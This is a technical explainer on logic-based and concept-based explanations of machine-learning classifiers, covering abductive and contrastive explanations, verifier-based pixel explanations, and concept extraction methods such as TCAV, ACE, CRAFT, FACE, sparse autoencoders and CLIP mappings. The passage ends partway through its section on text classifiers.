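# Concept-based explanations for images, signals and text: extracting concepts and reasoning over them logically

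## What is a logic-based explanation, and why do images, signals and text need concepts first?

A logic-based explanation of a machine-learning model is a set of conditions from which the model's output follows. For a single decision, the conditions are facts about one input that guarantee the predicted class even if the rest of the input changes. For a whole class, they form a rule that picks out the inputs the model assigns to that class. Research on logic-based explanations is part of explainable AI, the field that tries to make the outputs of trained models understandable to people. Most of this research is post-hoc, meaning it explains a model that has already been trained, without changing it.

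The better-known explanation methods, such as LIME and SHAP, score each part of an input by how much it contributed to the output. Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* that these methods rely on sampling and local approximation, so their scores guarantee nothing about untested inputs. A logic-based explanation does come with such a guarantee, but it needs conditions that are either true or false and that mean something to the person reading them.

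### A table has such conditions, a photograph does not

*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025) uses a small network trained on a breast cancer database as its worked example. Each of the network's nine inputs is a column of the database that records a property of a patient's cell sample. The first explanation consists of three of these columns. A pathologist can look up what the three columns record and disagree with the network about them. Because the sixth column records the same property for every patient, a rule about patients in general can include a condition on it.

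Unstructured data (images, sound and sensor recordings, text) also reach the model as numbers. Each number could be treated as a column, but what that column describes would change from one input to the next. The pixel in row 12, column 40 lies on a ship's hull in one photograph and on sky in the next, and if the photographer steps to the left, different pixels show the same ship. Similarly, the 900th sample of a heart recording falls on a beat in one patient and between beats in another. In text, words have meaning, but the characters that spell them do not, and "the seventh word" is not a fixed property of documents. "This pixel has brightness 0.4" is a valid logical statement, but a reader learns nothing from it and it doesn't carry over to the next picture.

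Researchers therefore put concepts between the raw input and the logical explanation. A concept is a property an input may have that people can name or recognise, such as "striped" or "sea". "Sea is present" is then a predicate, a statement that is true or false of an input, and it means the same thing for every photograph. With such predicates, the definitions developed for tables apply again.

### Abductive and contrastive explanations

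The two basic definitions appear in their usual form in Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*. Take a classifier $M$ with features $1,\dots,n$, an input $v=(v_1,\dots,v_n)$ and its prediction $M(v)=k$. An abductive explanation is a set $X$ of features such that

$$\forall x:\ \Big(\bigwedge_{i\in X} x_i=v_i\Big)\rightarrow M(x)=k$$

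and no proper subset of $X$ has this property. In words: keep these features fixed, and the prediction stays the same whatever the others do. A contrastive explanation is a set $Y$ such that

$$\exists x:\ \Big(\bigwedge_{i\notin Y} x_i=v_i\Big)\wedge M(x)\neq k$$

and again no proper subset will do. Here everything outside $Y$ stays fixed, and some change to the features in $Y$ alters the prediction. An abductive explanation answers "why this class?" and a contrastive one "what would have to change for another class?"

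Suppose a classifier sorts harbour photographs using three predicates: $H$ (a hull is present), $S$ (sea is present) and $C$ (a crane is present), each 1 or 0. It predicts "ship" when $3H+2S+C$ is at least 4. Three predicates have only eight combinations of values, so we can list the classifier's prediction for each one.

| H | S | C | 3H + 2S + C | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 | ship |
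| 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 | ship |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 | ship |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | not ship |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | not ship |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | not ship |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | not ship |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | not ship |

In the first-row photograph, $H$, $S$ and $C$ are all present. If we fix $H$ and $S$ and let $C$ vary, the sum is 5 or 6, so the prediction does not change. If we fix $H$ and $C$ and let $S$ vary, the sum is 4 or 6, which is also enough. Fixing $S$ and $C$ is not enough, because the sum falls to 3 when the hull is missing. No single predicate is enough either, since the hull alone guarantees only 3. The abductive explanations are therefore $\{H,S\}$ and $\{H,C\}$.

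To find the contrastive explanations, we remove concepts until the prediction changes. Removing the hull lowers the sum to 3 and changes the prediction, so $\{H\}$ is one. Removing only the sea leaves 4 and removing only the crane leaves 5, and the prediction is still "ship" in both cases. Removing both leaves 3, so $\{S,C\}$ is the other. It counts even though it has more members than $\{H\}$, because "smallest" in these definitions means only that the set stops working if it loses any one member. Finding the set with the fewest members is a harder problem.

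The two families determine each other, because each consists of the minimal hitting sets of the other. A hitting set of a family of sets shares at least one member with every set in the family, and it is minimal if removing any member would leave some set without a match. The minimal hitting sets of $\{H\}$ and $\{S,C\}$ are $\{H,S\}$ and $\{H,C\}$, since any hitting set must contain $H$ and at least one of $S$ and $C$. In the other direction, $\{H\}$ hits both $\{H,S\}$ and $\{H,C\}$ through $H$, while $\{S,C\}$ hits the first through $S$ and the second through $C$.

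*On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020) proves that this relationship holds for classifiers in general, not just for these weights. *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (2023) credits the underlying result to model-based diagnosis, the study of which faulty components account for a device's misbehaviour. Fixing the features in $X$ guarantees the prediction exactly when changing only features outside $X$ cannot alter it, which means that every set of features whose change can alter the prediction has a member in $X$. So the sufficient sets are the hitting sets of the contrastive explanations, and the abductive explanations are the minimal ones. The same argument with the roles exchanged shows that the contrastive explanations are the minimal hitting sets of the abductive explanations.

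It follows, as *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) sets out, that a feature occurs in some abductive explanation if and only if it occurs in some contrastive one. All three harbour predicates occur in both kinds of explanation, while a fourth predicate with weight 0, such as "seagull", would occur in neither. The duality also lets anyone who has computed one family of explanations derive the other. The difficulty of computing the first family depends on the classifier. For a decision tree over true-or-false features, *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021) shows how to compute all the contrastive explanations of an input in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows only moderately with the size of the tree.

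The three "ship" rows in the table are those with a hull and at least one of the other two predicates, so the class rule is to predict "ship" exactly when $H\wedge(S\vee C)$. Joining the first photograph's two abductive explanations with "or" gives an equivalent rule, $(H\wedge S)\vee(H\wedge C)$, because every weight is positive and the photograph has every predicate present. In general, the explanations of one input cover only part of its class.

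### What happens when the features are pixels

The definitions allow features to be pixels, and several groups compute abductive explanations over pixels. The standard procedure, which Refaeli and colleagues describe as greedy remove-and-verify, starts with every feature fixed. It frees one feature and calls a verifier, a program that tries to prove that the network's prediction stays the same for every input in a given region or to find a counterexample. If the proof succeeds, the feature stays free; otherwise, the procedure fixes it again. It then moves on to the next feature. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) builds minimal explanations from repeated verifier calls in the same way.

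Suppose we test the harbour classifier's features in the order $H$, $S$, $C$. Freeing $H$ fails. Freeing $S$ works because the sum stays at 4 or more, but freeing $C$ as well fails, so the explanation is $\{H,C\}$. The order $H$, $C$, $S$ gives $\{H,S\}$, so the order determines which explanation the user sees. Testing each feature separately and freeing every one that passes would be quicker, but it is unsound because $S$ and $C$ each pass alone, while freeing both can change the "ship" prediction. Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026) state this as a general proposition in *FAME* to explain why the work is hard to run in parallel.

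The procedure needs about one verifier call per feature, so an image from MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, needs about 784 calls, one for each pixel. Each call solves an NP-hard problem, for which every known method can take exponential time in the worst case. Finding the explanation with the fewest features is harder and may take exponentially many calls. Refaeli and colleagues looked for an easier case in networks that are sums of separate parts. If each part depends on a single feature, the number of calls grows only in proportion to the number of features. But they prove that the problem is as hard as in the general case once parts can combine a small, constant number of features.

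Researchers also weaken the guarantee to make progress. In most of this work, the free pixels can vary only within a radius $\epsilon$ of their original values, which may be a quarter of the brightness range or a much narrower band. This restriction is reasonable, because an unrestricted guarantee would also have to hold for every pattern of noise, but a pixel-level explanation then guarantees considerably less than the formula above suggests.

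De Palma and colleagues report that networks with 20 to 60 ReLUs, the simple non-linear units that make verification hard, are about the limit for explanations in which the verifier has shown every pixel to be indispensable. On a network with 20 ReLUs, at a radius of 0.1, their method took 21 seconds per MNIST image and kept 71 pixels on average. They also tested a seven-layer convolutional network with about 17 million parameters and 230,000 ReLUs. At a radius of 0.25, a standard explanation for this network took about four hours per MNIST image and kept 452 of the 784 pixels; on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, it took just over seven hours. These figures are averages over only three images, so they are rough. More importantly, the verifier did not show that any of the kept pixels were necessary. They stayed in the explanation because the queries reached their 60-second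 time limit.

The same paper offers a workaround that lets the undecided pixels vary too, then looks for pixels that change the prediction. This cut the MNIST time to about 74 minutes and identified 207 decisive pixels among 457. On one digit, the decisive pixels trace a recognisable change into another digit, which De Palma and colleagues fairly count as a success. However, the reader recognises the stroke by using a concept that nobody has named or checked.

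Boumazouza and colleagues used a deeper architecture, a small residual network with two residual blocks, and produced what they believe are the first formal explanations for a residual network on CIFAR-10. Exact methods ran out of time or memory on this network. Their method replaces the network with upper and lower bounds that are quick to compute, and it took about 32 minutes per image on a data-centre graphics processor. The explanations are sound, but they are minimal only relative to those bounds, so they may include pixels that a better verifier would exclude. They are also large, containing roughly half to three quarters of the image. The main stage excluded 476 of 1,024 pixels on average, but the paper gives a figure of only 241 for the full pipeline and doesn't reconcile the two.

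An explanation can also be a logical formula instead of a set of pixels. Kolárik, Labbaf and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, compute formulas that can relate several pixels to each other. Their method works on deep networks that earlier logic-based methods could not handle. They report that the formulas are still large and complex, and that people need another tool to visualise them.

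Verifiers are improving, and the time per image will probably keep falling. But speed will not solve the problem of meaning, because even an instant verifier would return a list of pixels for one photograph, with no way to turn it into a rule about ships.

### From the network to the predicates

The alternative is to reason further up. Canizales and colleagues write a vision model as two functions, one after the other:

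$$M = M^{\text{head}}\circ M^{\text{enc}}$$

The encoder $M^{\text{enc}}$ turns the image into an activation vector, a list of numbers inside the network, and the head $M^{\text{head}}$ turns that vector into a class. The network often arranges the image's information so that particular directions in the vector space correspond to things people have names for. Explaining the classification then takes four steps, each of which can go wrong in its own way: split the model at some layer, extract concepts from the activation vectors there, turn the degree to which each concept is present into true or false, and compute explanations in terms of those values. After these steps, the head might look like the harbour classifier.

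When a model is split into an encoder and a head, the explanation doesn't cover how the encoder got from pixels to "hull", and any guarantee about the explanation covers the head at most. Some guarantees also restrict where the model can be split. *OPTIMUS-Prime* (2026), a method for minimal sufficient concept explanations, requires the layer it explains to be linear and that layer's inputs to be bounded.

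Extraction gives each concept a concept score, which measures how strongly the concept is present in the activation vector. This score often comes from a small classifier trained on activation vectors from images with and without the concept. Lee, Lanza and Wermter (2023) note in *From Neural Activations to Concepts* that such a classifier is trained separately from the network, so it may pick up a correlation that the network doesn't use. Single neurons are no more reliable as a source of concepts because they can mix several, which *OPTIMUS-Prime* lists as a limit on how readable its own explanations are. The list of concepts may also be missing one that matters.

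Turning the score into true or false requires a cut-off. If the hull score is 0.52 and the cut-off is 0.5, a hull counts as present and the photograph counts as showing a ship. With a cut-off of 0.55, $H=0$, even though the network has not changed. The logic treats both cases as equally certain because a predicate doesn't record how close the score was to the cut-off.

The proofs in the reasoning step are about the formula, and what they establish may not hold for the network. For example, $\{H,S\}$ provably suffices for $3H+2S+C\geq 4$. But suppose the activation vector also encodes an unnamed concept, such as haze, and the real head subtracts 2 when haze is present. A hazy photograph with hull and sea but without $C$ then scores 3, so the real head does not predict "ship". Boumazouza and colleagues note in passing that a guarantee computed on a surrogate, a simpler model that stands in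 for the original, need not hold for the original.

One can instead test the real head by editing its activation vector to remove a chosen concept, a method called concept erasure. Canizales and colleagues define their concept-level explanations this way, but acknowledge that in practice erasing one concept may shift the strength of others. If erasing the sea in the harbour photograph also erased the crane, the sum would drop from 6 to 3, and the sea alone would seem able to change the prediction, although according to the formula it can't.

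A concept bottleneck model is a network that first predicts a set of concepts and then predicts the class from those concepts alone. Its designers build this two-step structure and the concepts into the model during training, so nobody has to extract the concepts afterwards. The original version was trained on images labelled with both concepts and classes.

### Fidelity, faithfulness and being right

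Suppose someone has completed all four steps and proposes a rule for the class "ship". The easiest check is the rule's fidelity, the share of inputs on which it predicts the same output as the model. Take 100 harbour photographs, 50 with hull and sea but no crane, and 50 with none of the three. The rules "ship if there is a hull" and "ship if there is sea" both have 100% fidelity on these photographs, and so does the true rule $H\wedge(S\vee C)$. A photograph of a hull on a trailer, inland, would show that the first rule is wrong, since the classifier gives that image 3 points and rejects it, but the collection has no such photograph.

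Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model actually uses. High fidelity does not guarantee it, and a larger test set from the same harbour wouldn't help as long as hulls and sea always appear together. Lee and colleagues caution about the same problem one step earlier, in concept classifiers, where a score can agree with the data while the network relies on something else. Testing faithfulness usually means intervening on the model and observing the effect on its output.

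An explanation can be faithful even when the model's prediction is wrong. Suppose the encoder mistakes the long curved roof of a waterside warehouse for a hull. The classifier then has $H=1$ and $S=1$ and predicts "ship". The explanation $\{H,S\}$ is faithful because those two predicates determined the output. Someone repairing the model needs this explanation more than a plausible one. Canizales and colleagues apply their explanations to misclassified images for this purpose, looking for the concepts whose erasure corrects the model's decision.

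## How are concepts extracted from a trained image model?

The harbour classifier started with its predicates $H$, $S$ and $C$ already defined. The encoder of a real image model outputs an activation vector of several hundred numbers or more, none of which is labelled "hull". Since a single neuron can respond to several concepts, researchers look for directions in the space of activation vectors, where each direction is a weighted combination of neurons.

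The assumption behind this search is the linear representation hypothesis. As Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) set it out in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, an activation vector $a$ is roughly a weighted sum of concept directions:

$$a\approx\sum_{k=1}^{m} z_k\,d_k$$

Each $d_k$ is a vector of length 1 that represents a concept people can recognise, and $z_k$ is the strength of that concept in the image. Under the hypothesis, there are also far more directions $d_k$ than neurons, the directions are nearly perpendicular, and only a few $z_k$ are nonzero for any one image.

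A space with 500 dimensions has room for only 500 exactly perpendicular directions. A network that stores thousands of concepts there must let them overlap slightly, an arrangement known as superposition. The overlap does little harm as long as few concepts are active at once. To read off concept $j$, take the dot product of its direction with the activation vector:

$$d_j\cdot a\approx z_j+\sum_{k\neq j} z_k\,(d_j\cdot d_k)$$

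If five other concepts are active at strength 1 and each overlaps with $d_j$ by at most 0.02, the reading is off by at most 0.1.

Chiaburu and colleagues stress that a set of directions can meet all these structural conditions and still mean nothing to people. They also cite work arguing that some concepts can't be represented by a single direction. The methods below nevertheless all look for directions, using labelled examples, the activations alone, or captions.

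### Directions from labelled examples

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. To find a direction for "striped", the analyst collects photographs of striped things and a set of random photographs, runs both through the encoder, and trains a linear classifier to tell their activation vectors apart. The concept vector $v_C$ is perpendicular to the classifier's flat boundary and points to the striped side. The collection can be small. For the class "dumbbell", Kim and colleagues used thirty search-engine pictures per concept and found that "arms" mattered most.

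The next step measures whether a small move along $v_C$ raises the model's score for a class. Let $h_k(a)$ be the head's raw score for class $k$. The sensitivity is the directional derivative

$$S_{C,k}(a)=\lim_{\epsilon\to 0}\frac{h_k(a+\epsilon v_C)-h_k(a)}{\epsilon}=\nabla h_k(a)\cdot v_C$$

and the TCAV score is the share of images labelled $k$ for which $S_{C,k}$ is positive. A score of 0.9 for stripes and zebras would mean that a small push towards "striped" raises the zebra score in 90% of the zebra photographs.

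Training a classifier to separate any two sets of images produces a vector, even if both sets are random. Kim and colleagues therefore retrain the classifier, typically 500 times, against different random images, and keep a concept only if its TCAV scores differ significantly from 0.5. In one zebra test, this removed a spuriously high score for "dotted".

They also tested TCAV where the right answer was roughly known. They wrote captions onto photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and trained four networks, each with a different share of wrong captions. A network that still classifies well without captions must be using the picture, and the TCAV scores closely tracked accuracy on photographs without captions. Fifty people used heat maps of pixel importance to judge whether the picture or the caption mattered more, and they were right only 52% of the time, about as often as by guessing.

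The concept vector is the part a logical reasoner can use. The dot product $v_C\cdot a$ gives each image a concept score, and a cut-off turns the score into a predicate. The TCAV score is less useful here because it describes a whole class and only concerns tiny changes. In the harbour classifier, raising any of the three concepts raises the sum $3H+2S+C$, so hull, sea and crane would each get a TCAV score of 1, even though $\{H,S\}$ guarantees "ship" and $\{S,C\}$ does not. Whenever $h_k$ is linear in the activations, the gradient is the same for every image, so the TCAV score can only be 0 or 1.

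The concept vector also reflects anything else the example images share. Suppose an activation vector has just two coordinates, one for hull and one for sea, and the ship score equals the hull coordinate. If most of the analyst's sea photographs also show ships, the classifier's normal vector might be $(0.6,\,0.8)$ instead of $(0,\,1)$. The sensitivity to "sea" is then 0.6 for every image, so the TCAV score is 1, even though the ship score does not depend on the sea coordinate.

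### Clusters of image segments

TCAV can only test concepts that somebody has thought of. Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) make this objection in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* and propose ACE, which needs no concept labels. ACE takes images of one class (50 were enough in their experiments) and cuts each into segments at three levels of detail. It resizes every segment to the network's input size, runs it through the encoder and groups segments with similar activation vectors. It then discards the outliers in each group and computes a TCAV score for every remaining group. For police vans, the groups include one of tyres and one of police logos.

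In one test, about thirty participants had to find the odd one out among six images. They succeeded 99% of the time with ACE's concepts and 97% with hand-labelled ones. They agreed less on what to call the concepts. On average, 56% described a concept with the word participants used most often for it or a synonym. Some concepts surprised the researchers. The most important one for "basketball" was the players' jersey rather than the ball, and the researchers found a jersey in 48 of the 50 training images they checked.

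Ghorbani and colleagues also look for the "smallest sufficient concepts" of a class by adding concepts in order of importance and measuring accuracy over 1,000 images. The top five concepts recovered about 80% of the original accuracy, and removing them made the network misclassify more than 80% of the images it had classified correctly. This is much weaker than an abductive explanation because the results are averages over test images and don't guarantee anything about a particular image.

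ACE puts every segment in exactly one group, so a segment that shows a hull in the water has to count as either hull ($H$) or sea ($S$). This makes it awkward to reason with $H\wedge S$.

### Concepts as factors of a matrix

Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022) avoid this restriction in *CRAFT*, a method that replaces clustering with non-negative matrix factorisation. They choose the images that the model assigns to a class, including those it assigns wrongly, and cut them into crops. The activation vectors of the $n$ crops form the rows of a matrix $A$ with $p$ columns, one per neuron. CRAFT then solves

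$$\min_{U\geq 0,\;W\geq 0}\ \tfrac12\,\lVert A-UW^{\top}\rVert_F^2$$

where the norm adds up the squared differences between all entries. The $r$ columns of $W$ are the concept vectors, and each row of $U$ holds one crop's concept scores. The number of concepts $r$ is far smaller than $n$ or $p$. With three crops, three neurons and two concepts, a factorisation could look like this:

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&1&0\\0&1&2\\2&2&2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}2&1&0\\0&1&2\end{pmatrix}$$

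The first crop contains only the first concept, say "hull", the second crop contains only "sea", and the third contains both. The middle neuron responds to either concept, so that neuron alone can't distinguish them. For a new image, CRAFT keeps $W$ fixed and finds the non-negative scores $u$ that best reproduce the image's activation vector.

A reasoner thus receives $r$ scores per image. Their scale is arbitrary, because doubling a column of $W$ and halving the matching column of $U$ leaves the product unchanged. A score of 2 therefore means nothing until someone fixes the scale, and any cut-off depends on that scale.

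Networks tend to merge the concepts of a class as they approach the output, so a factor sometimes appears to mix several concepts. In that case, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops that score highest on the factor and factorises their activations again at an earlier layer, which splits it into sub-concepts. To rank the concepts, CRAFT randomly perturbs their scores, passes the reconstructed activations through the head and records how the output varies. A concept's importance is its total Sobol index, the share of the variance that would remain if all other concepts stayed fixed. Unlike the TCAV score, this measure accounts for large changes and interactions between concepts.

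The human experiments in *CRAFT* tested whether explanations help people predict a model's output on unseen images. In a husky-versus-wolf task with a biased model, participants without a real explanation were right 56% to 66% of the time over three sessions, while those with CRAFT were right 91% to 97% of the time. On leaf photographs, CRAFT raised average accuracy by 15%, about the same as the best heat maps. On a task with two species of fox, meant to represent complex failures, participants who saw CRAFT's explanations scored 13% lower than the baseline group, and none of the other methods beat the baseline either. This is discouraging because people repairing a model most need help with complex failures.

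Fel and colleagues also asked people to find the odd one out among five image crops from the same class. Non-experts succeeded 61% of the time with CRAFT's concepts and 67% with its sub-concepts, compared with 20% for random guessing. For machine-learning experts, the improvement from sub-concepts was not statistically significant.

### Factors that keep the prediction

Reconstruction error measures the difference between $A$ and $UW^{\top}$ regardless of whether that difference affects the head's output. In the hazy harbour example, the real head subtracts 2 for an unnamed haze concept. If haze varies little across the crops, the factorisation can leave it out while barely increasing the error, and the head then predicts "ship" from the reconstructed activations but not from the originals.

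Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025) measured how much this matters in *FACE*. They took images that a network called ResNet-34 had classified correctly, factorised the activations and ran the head on the reconstructions. With CRAFT's factors, accuracy for the class "train" fell from 100% to 40%. Their own method adds a term to the objective:

$$\min_{U\geq 0,\;W\geq 0}\ \tfrac12\,\lVert A-UW^{\top}\rVert_F^2+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(h(A)\,\Vert\,h(UW^{\top})\big)$$

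The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero only if the two are identical. Here it compares the class probabilities from the original activations with those from the reconstruction, and $\lambda$ sets its weight.

Bhusal and colleagues compared FACE with CRAFT and with ICE, an earlier factorisation method. They used 10,000 correctly classified images from ten classes of ImageNet, a large photograph collection, 5,000 from five classes of COCO, which shows everyday objects, and 4,000 from four attributes of CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces. Every method extracted 25 concepts. The deletion score is higher when accuracy drops faster as the most important concepts disappear. The figures for ResNet-34 are:

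| Dataset | KL, ICE | KL, CRAFT | KL, FACE | Deletion, ICE | Deletion, CRAFT | Deletion, FACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.359 | 0.240 | 0.220 | 0.484 | 0.752 | 0.891 |
| COCO | 0.596 | 0.600 | 0.458 | 0.632 | 0.691 | 0.894 |
| CelebA | 0.212 | 0.110 | 0.021 | 0.365 | 0.604 | 0.635 |

FACE wins in every row. On MobileNetV2, a smaller network, its lead in divergence on ImageNet is wider, at 0.221 against CRAFT's 0.400.

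The paper also uses Pinsker's inequality to guarantee that $\lVert p-q\rVert_1\leq\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$, where $p$ and $q$ are the class probabilities before and after the reconstruction. This bound is correct but fairly loose. An appendix reports an average KL divergence of 0.302 on ImageNet, which gives a bound of 0.777, so a class that leads the runner-up by less than that could still lose its lead. The measured distance is 0.532, so about 27% of the probability moves to other classes on average.

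The same appendix casts doubt on whether the new term is responsible for the ImageNet result. If the term worked as intended, a larger weight should lower the divergence. However, the average divergence is 0.302 both at $\lambda=10^{-25}$, where the term is practically absent, and at $\lambda=10^{-5}$, the paper's recommended strength for ImageNet. It then rises to 0.420 at $\lambda=0.1$ and 1.744 at $\lambda=10^{5}$. FACE also uses a different optimiser from classical factorisation, which may account for some of its lead. (The appendix's 0.302 doesn't match the 0.220 in the main results, although both are for ResNet-34 on ImageNet.) On CelebA, Bhusal and colleagues use a weight of $10^{5}$ and get a fifth of CRAFT's divergence, so the term may well work as intended there.

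Matching the predictions is still the right requirement, because a logical explanation built on the factors needs the head to behave the same on the reconstruction. But this requirement constrains the 25 factors jointly and doesn't ensure that each one means anything to people. Bhusal and colleagues acknowledge that they ran no human study. For the class "grey hair", CRAFT's top concept shows hair, while FACE's shows facial features. They take this difference as evidence of what the model uses, and they may be right, but a user would find the FACE concept harder to name.

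### Sparse autoencoders

CRAFT and FACE extract a couple of dozen concepts for one class at a time. A sparse autoencoder learns thousands for a whole dataset. It is a small network that takes the image model's activation vector $a$ and computes

$$z=\sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(a-b)+b_{\text{enc}}\big),\qquad \hat a=W_{\text{dec}}\,z+b$$

where $\sigma$ is a simple non-linear function. Training makes $\hat a$ close to $a$ while keeping most entries of $z$ at or near zero. The columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ play the part of the directions $d_k$ in the linear representation hypothesis, and the entries of $z$, usually called features, are the concept scores.

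The features come without names, so vision researchers usually look at the images that activate a feature most strongly and infer what they have in common, as *Concept-SAE* (2025) describes. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) notes that this may fail for features that do not respond to one particular spot in the image. Finding that the top images look alike also doesn't establish that the feature influences the model's output, according to *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026).

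Chiaburu and colleagues measure how well a feature can be understood. They divide each image into a four-by-four grid and have a captioning model describe each patch. A language model takes the captions and activation strengths for five images that activate the feature strongly, and proposes a concept. It then predicts the feature's activation on ten more images. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual values.

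One study tried three types of autoencoder on three image models (DINOv2, ViT and SigLIP) and three datasets. Reconstruction was good in all 27 combinations, with $R^2$, the share of variance explained, between 0.89 and 0.99, but the average interpretability score never exceeded 0.43. The sparsest type, with under 1% of its features active at a time, had the highest average score. The plain type had about half its features active, so it is a poor test of a hypothesis that assumes sparsity.

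Some of the low scores may come from the test, since captions leave out visual detail and the language model can guess wrong. In a survey of 16 people, the automatic scores correlated with human ones at 0.62, but this figure is based on only 14 images, and its confidence interval is 0.13 to 0.87. The safest conclusion is that good reconstruction does not make features understandable.

Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) instead match features to human annotations in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*. They count a feature as true whenever its activation is above zero. For each annotated attribute, they pick the feature that matches it best, then add more features with a logical "or" until the match stops improving. This deals with feature splitting, in which one concept is spread over several features. "Striped" might correspond to $z_{12}\vee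 z_{40}$ if one feature responds to fine stripes and the other to broad ones. The procedure suits their own example, "striped belly", less well. If one feature responds to stripes and another to bellies, the concept requires "and", which the procedure cannot produce.

Klotz and colleagues then check the matches on pairs of synthetic images that differ in one attribute, such as a bird whose belly is plain in one image and striped in the other. The features matched to "striped" should switch on in the striped image. Larger autoencoders match the annotations better but tend to respond worse to these changes, so the researchers recommend a moderate size. Larger autoencoders match better partly because they have more features that can fit an annotation by chance. The researchers correct for this by subtracting the score of an untrained autoencoder.

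### Directions from captions

An analyst can define named concepts with text instead of collecting images for each one. CLIP, a model released by OpenAI, has an image encoder and a text encoder, trained together so that a picture and its caption receive similar vectors. The phrase "a photo of the sea" therefore has a vector $t$ that can be compared directly with CLIP's image vectors. The model under study has a different activation space, so the analyst must first fit a linear map between the two spaces.

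The only data needed are unlabelled images $x_1,\dots,x_N$. Each one goes through both encoders, which gives an activation vector $a_i$ from the model and a vector $e_i$ from CLIP. The map consists of a matrix $L$ and an offset $c$ that solve a least-squares problem:

$$\min_{L,\,c}\ \sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert L\,a_i+c-e_i\rVert^2$$

The score for "sea" is the dot product of the caption's vector with the mapped activation:

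$$t\cdot(La+c)=(L^{\top}t)\cdot a+t\cdot c$$

So $L^{\top}t$ is a concept vector in the model's own space and serves the same purpose as TCAV's $v_C$. One usually divides the dot product by the vectors' lengths to obtain a cosine. Once the map exists, an analyst can add a concept just by writing a new phrase, and can pass scores for any number of phrases to a reasoner.

The map leaves a residual $\rho(x)=e(x)-La(x)-c$, the part of CLIP's vector that it fails to reproduce. The error in the score is $t\cdot\rho(x)$, which can be large for some concepts even when the average residual is small. For example, a map that explains 95% of the total variance in CLIP's vectors can still miss a concept whose direction accounts for only 1%.

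Correlated concepts cause a more troublesome error. For example, a model might encode only whether a hull is present, and the map might be fitted to 100 photographs, of which 45 show a hull and sea, 45 show neither, 5 show only a hull and 5 show only sea. For simplicity, CLIP's value for "sea" is exactly 1 or 0 here. Of the 50 photographs with a hull, 45 show the sea, so the least-squares map assigns every hull a sea score of 0.9. Photographs without a hull get 0.1. The fit has a respectable $R^2$ of 0.64, although the model does not represent the sea. A boat on a trailer in a car park would also score 0.9 for "sea".

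The map can also discard information the model has learned. If it sends a feature to zero, no caption will match that feature, even though the head may depend on it. Errors in CLIP also carry over to the concept scores. If CLIP fails to distinguish two kinds of vessel, the scores will not distinguish them either.

### Whose concepts are they?

| Source of the directions | Labels needed | Who supplies the name | Whose concept it is |
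|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled examples (TCAV) | Example images for every concept | The analyst, beforehand | The analyst's |
| Clusters and factors (ACE, CRAFT, FACE) | None for concepts; images sorted by class | A person looking at the examples | Derived from the model's activations |
| Sparse autoencoders | None | A person or a language model, afterwards | Derived from the model's activations |
| Captions (CLIP) | None, given a trained CLIP | The analyst, by writing a phrase | The analyst's, as CLIP represents it |

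Unsupervised concepts come from the model's activations, but they also depend on the layer, crop size and number of concepts the analyst chooses, so they are only partly the model's own. A concept vector derived from labelled examples or a caption may correspond to something the model represents but never uses, or to something that merely accompanies the named concept.

Unsupervised methods have a practical advantage for logical explanations because they reconstruct the activation vector. Researchers can run the head on the reconstruction and measure how much of the prediction is preserved, as Bhusal and colleagues did with the trains. A list of named concepts doesn't allow this check by itself, and it can omit a concept such as haze without anybody noticing.

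A rule built from extracted concepts may read "factor 7 and factor 12 imply ship", and someone then has to work out what factor 7 represents. Language models can do some of this work. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) describes a method that feeds a blank white image to the vision encoder of a combined vision and language model, switches on a single feature and has the language part generate a description. Because the image is blank, the description has to come from the feature itself and not from whatever is common to the images that activate it most strongly.

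## How are concepts extracted from text and signals?

Text and signal classifiers also have an encoder and a head. Most current text encoders are Transformers, which compute an activation vector for each word or piece of a word and update it in each layer using other vectors in the text. The classifier then combines the vectors into one, often by averaging, and the head predicts the class from it.

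Text offers more starting points for extracting concepts than a photograph does, because words already have meanings. Suppose a classifier labels this restaurant review negative: "The food was not bad, but we waited an hour for the bill." A predicate can describe the words in the review, the answer to a question about it, or the activations it produces in the encoder.

### Words and phrases

The simplest predicate is true if a given word occurs. With the vocabulary "bad", "not", "waited" and "delicious", the review becomes the row $(1,1,1,0)$. Each column means the same thing for every review, as in a table.

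*Extending Logic Explained Networks to Text Classification* (Jain, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2022) explains classifiers with such predicates. A logic explained network is a small neural network that takes inputs between 0 and 1 and is penalised during training for relying on many of them. It can serve as the classifier or imitate an existing one. To explain one prediction, the original method joins the words with high weights using "and", negating the absent ones.

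This goes wrong for a question on Stack Overflow, a question site for programmers. The question asks which .NET collection to use for a certain job, and the model tags it "C#", although that word does not appear in it. The original method explains the tag with $\neg\text{C\#}\wedge\text{.NET}$, which wrongly implies that the absence of "C#" supported the tag. Jain and colleagues' improved version, LENp, flips each term in turn and keeps it only if the tag's predicted probability falls. Adding "C#" raises the probability, so only ".NET" remains.

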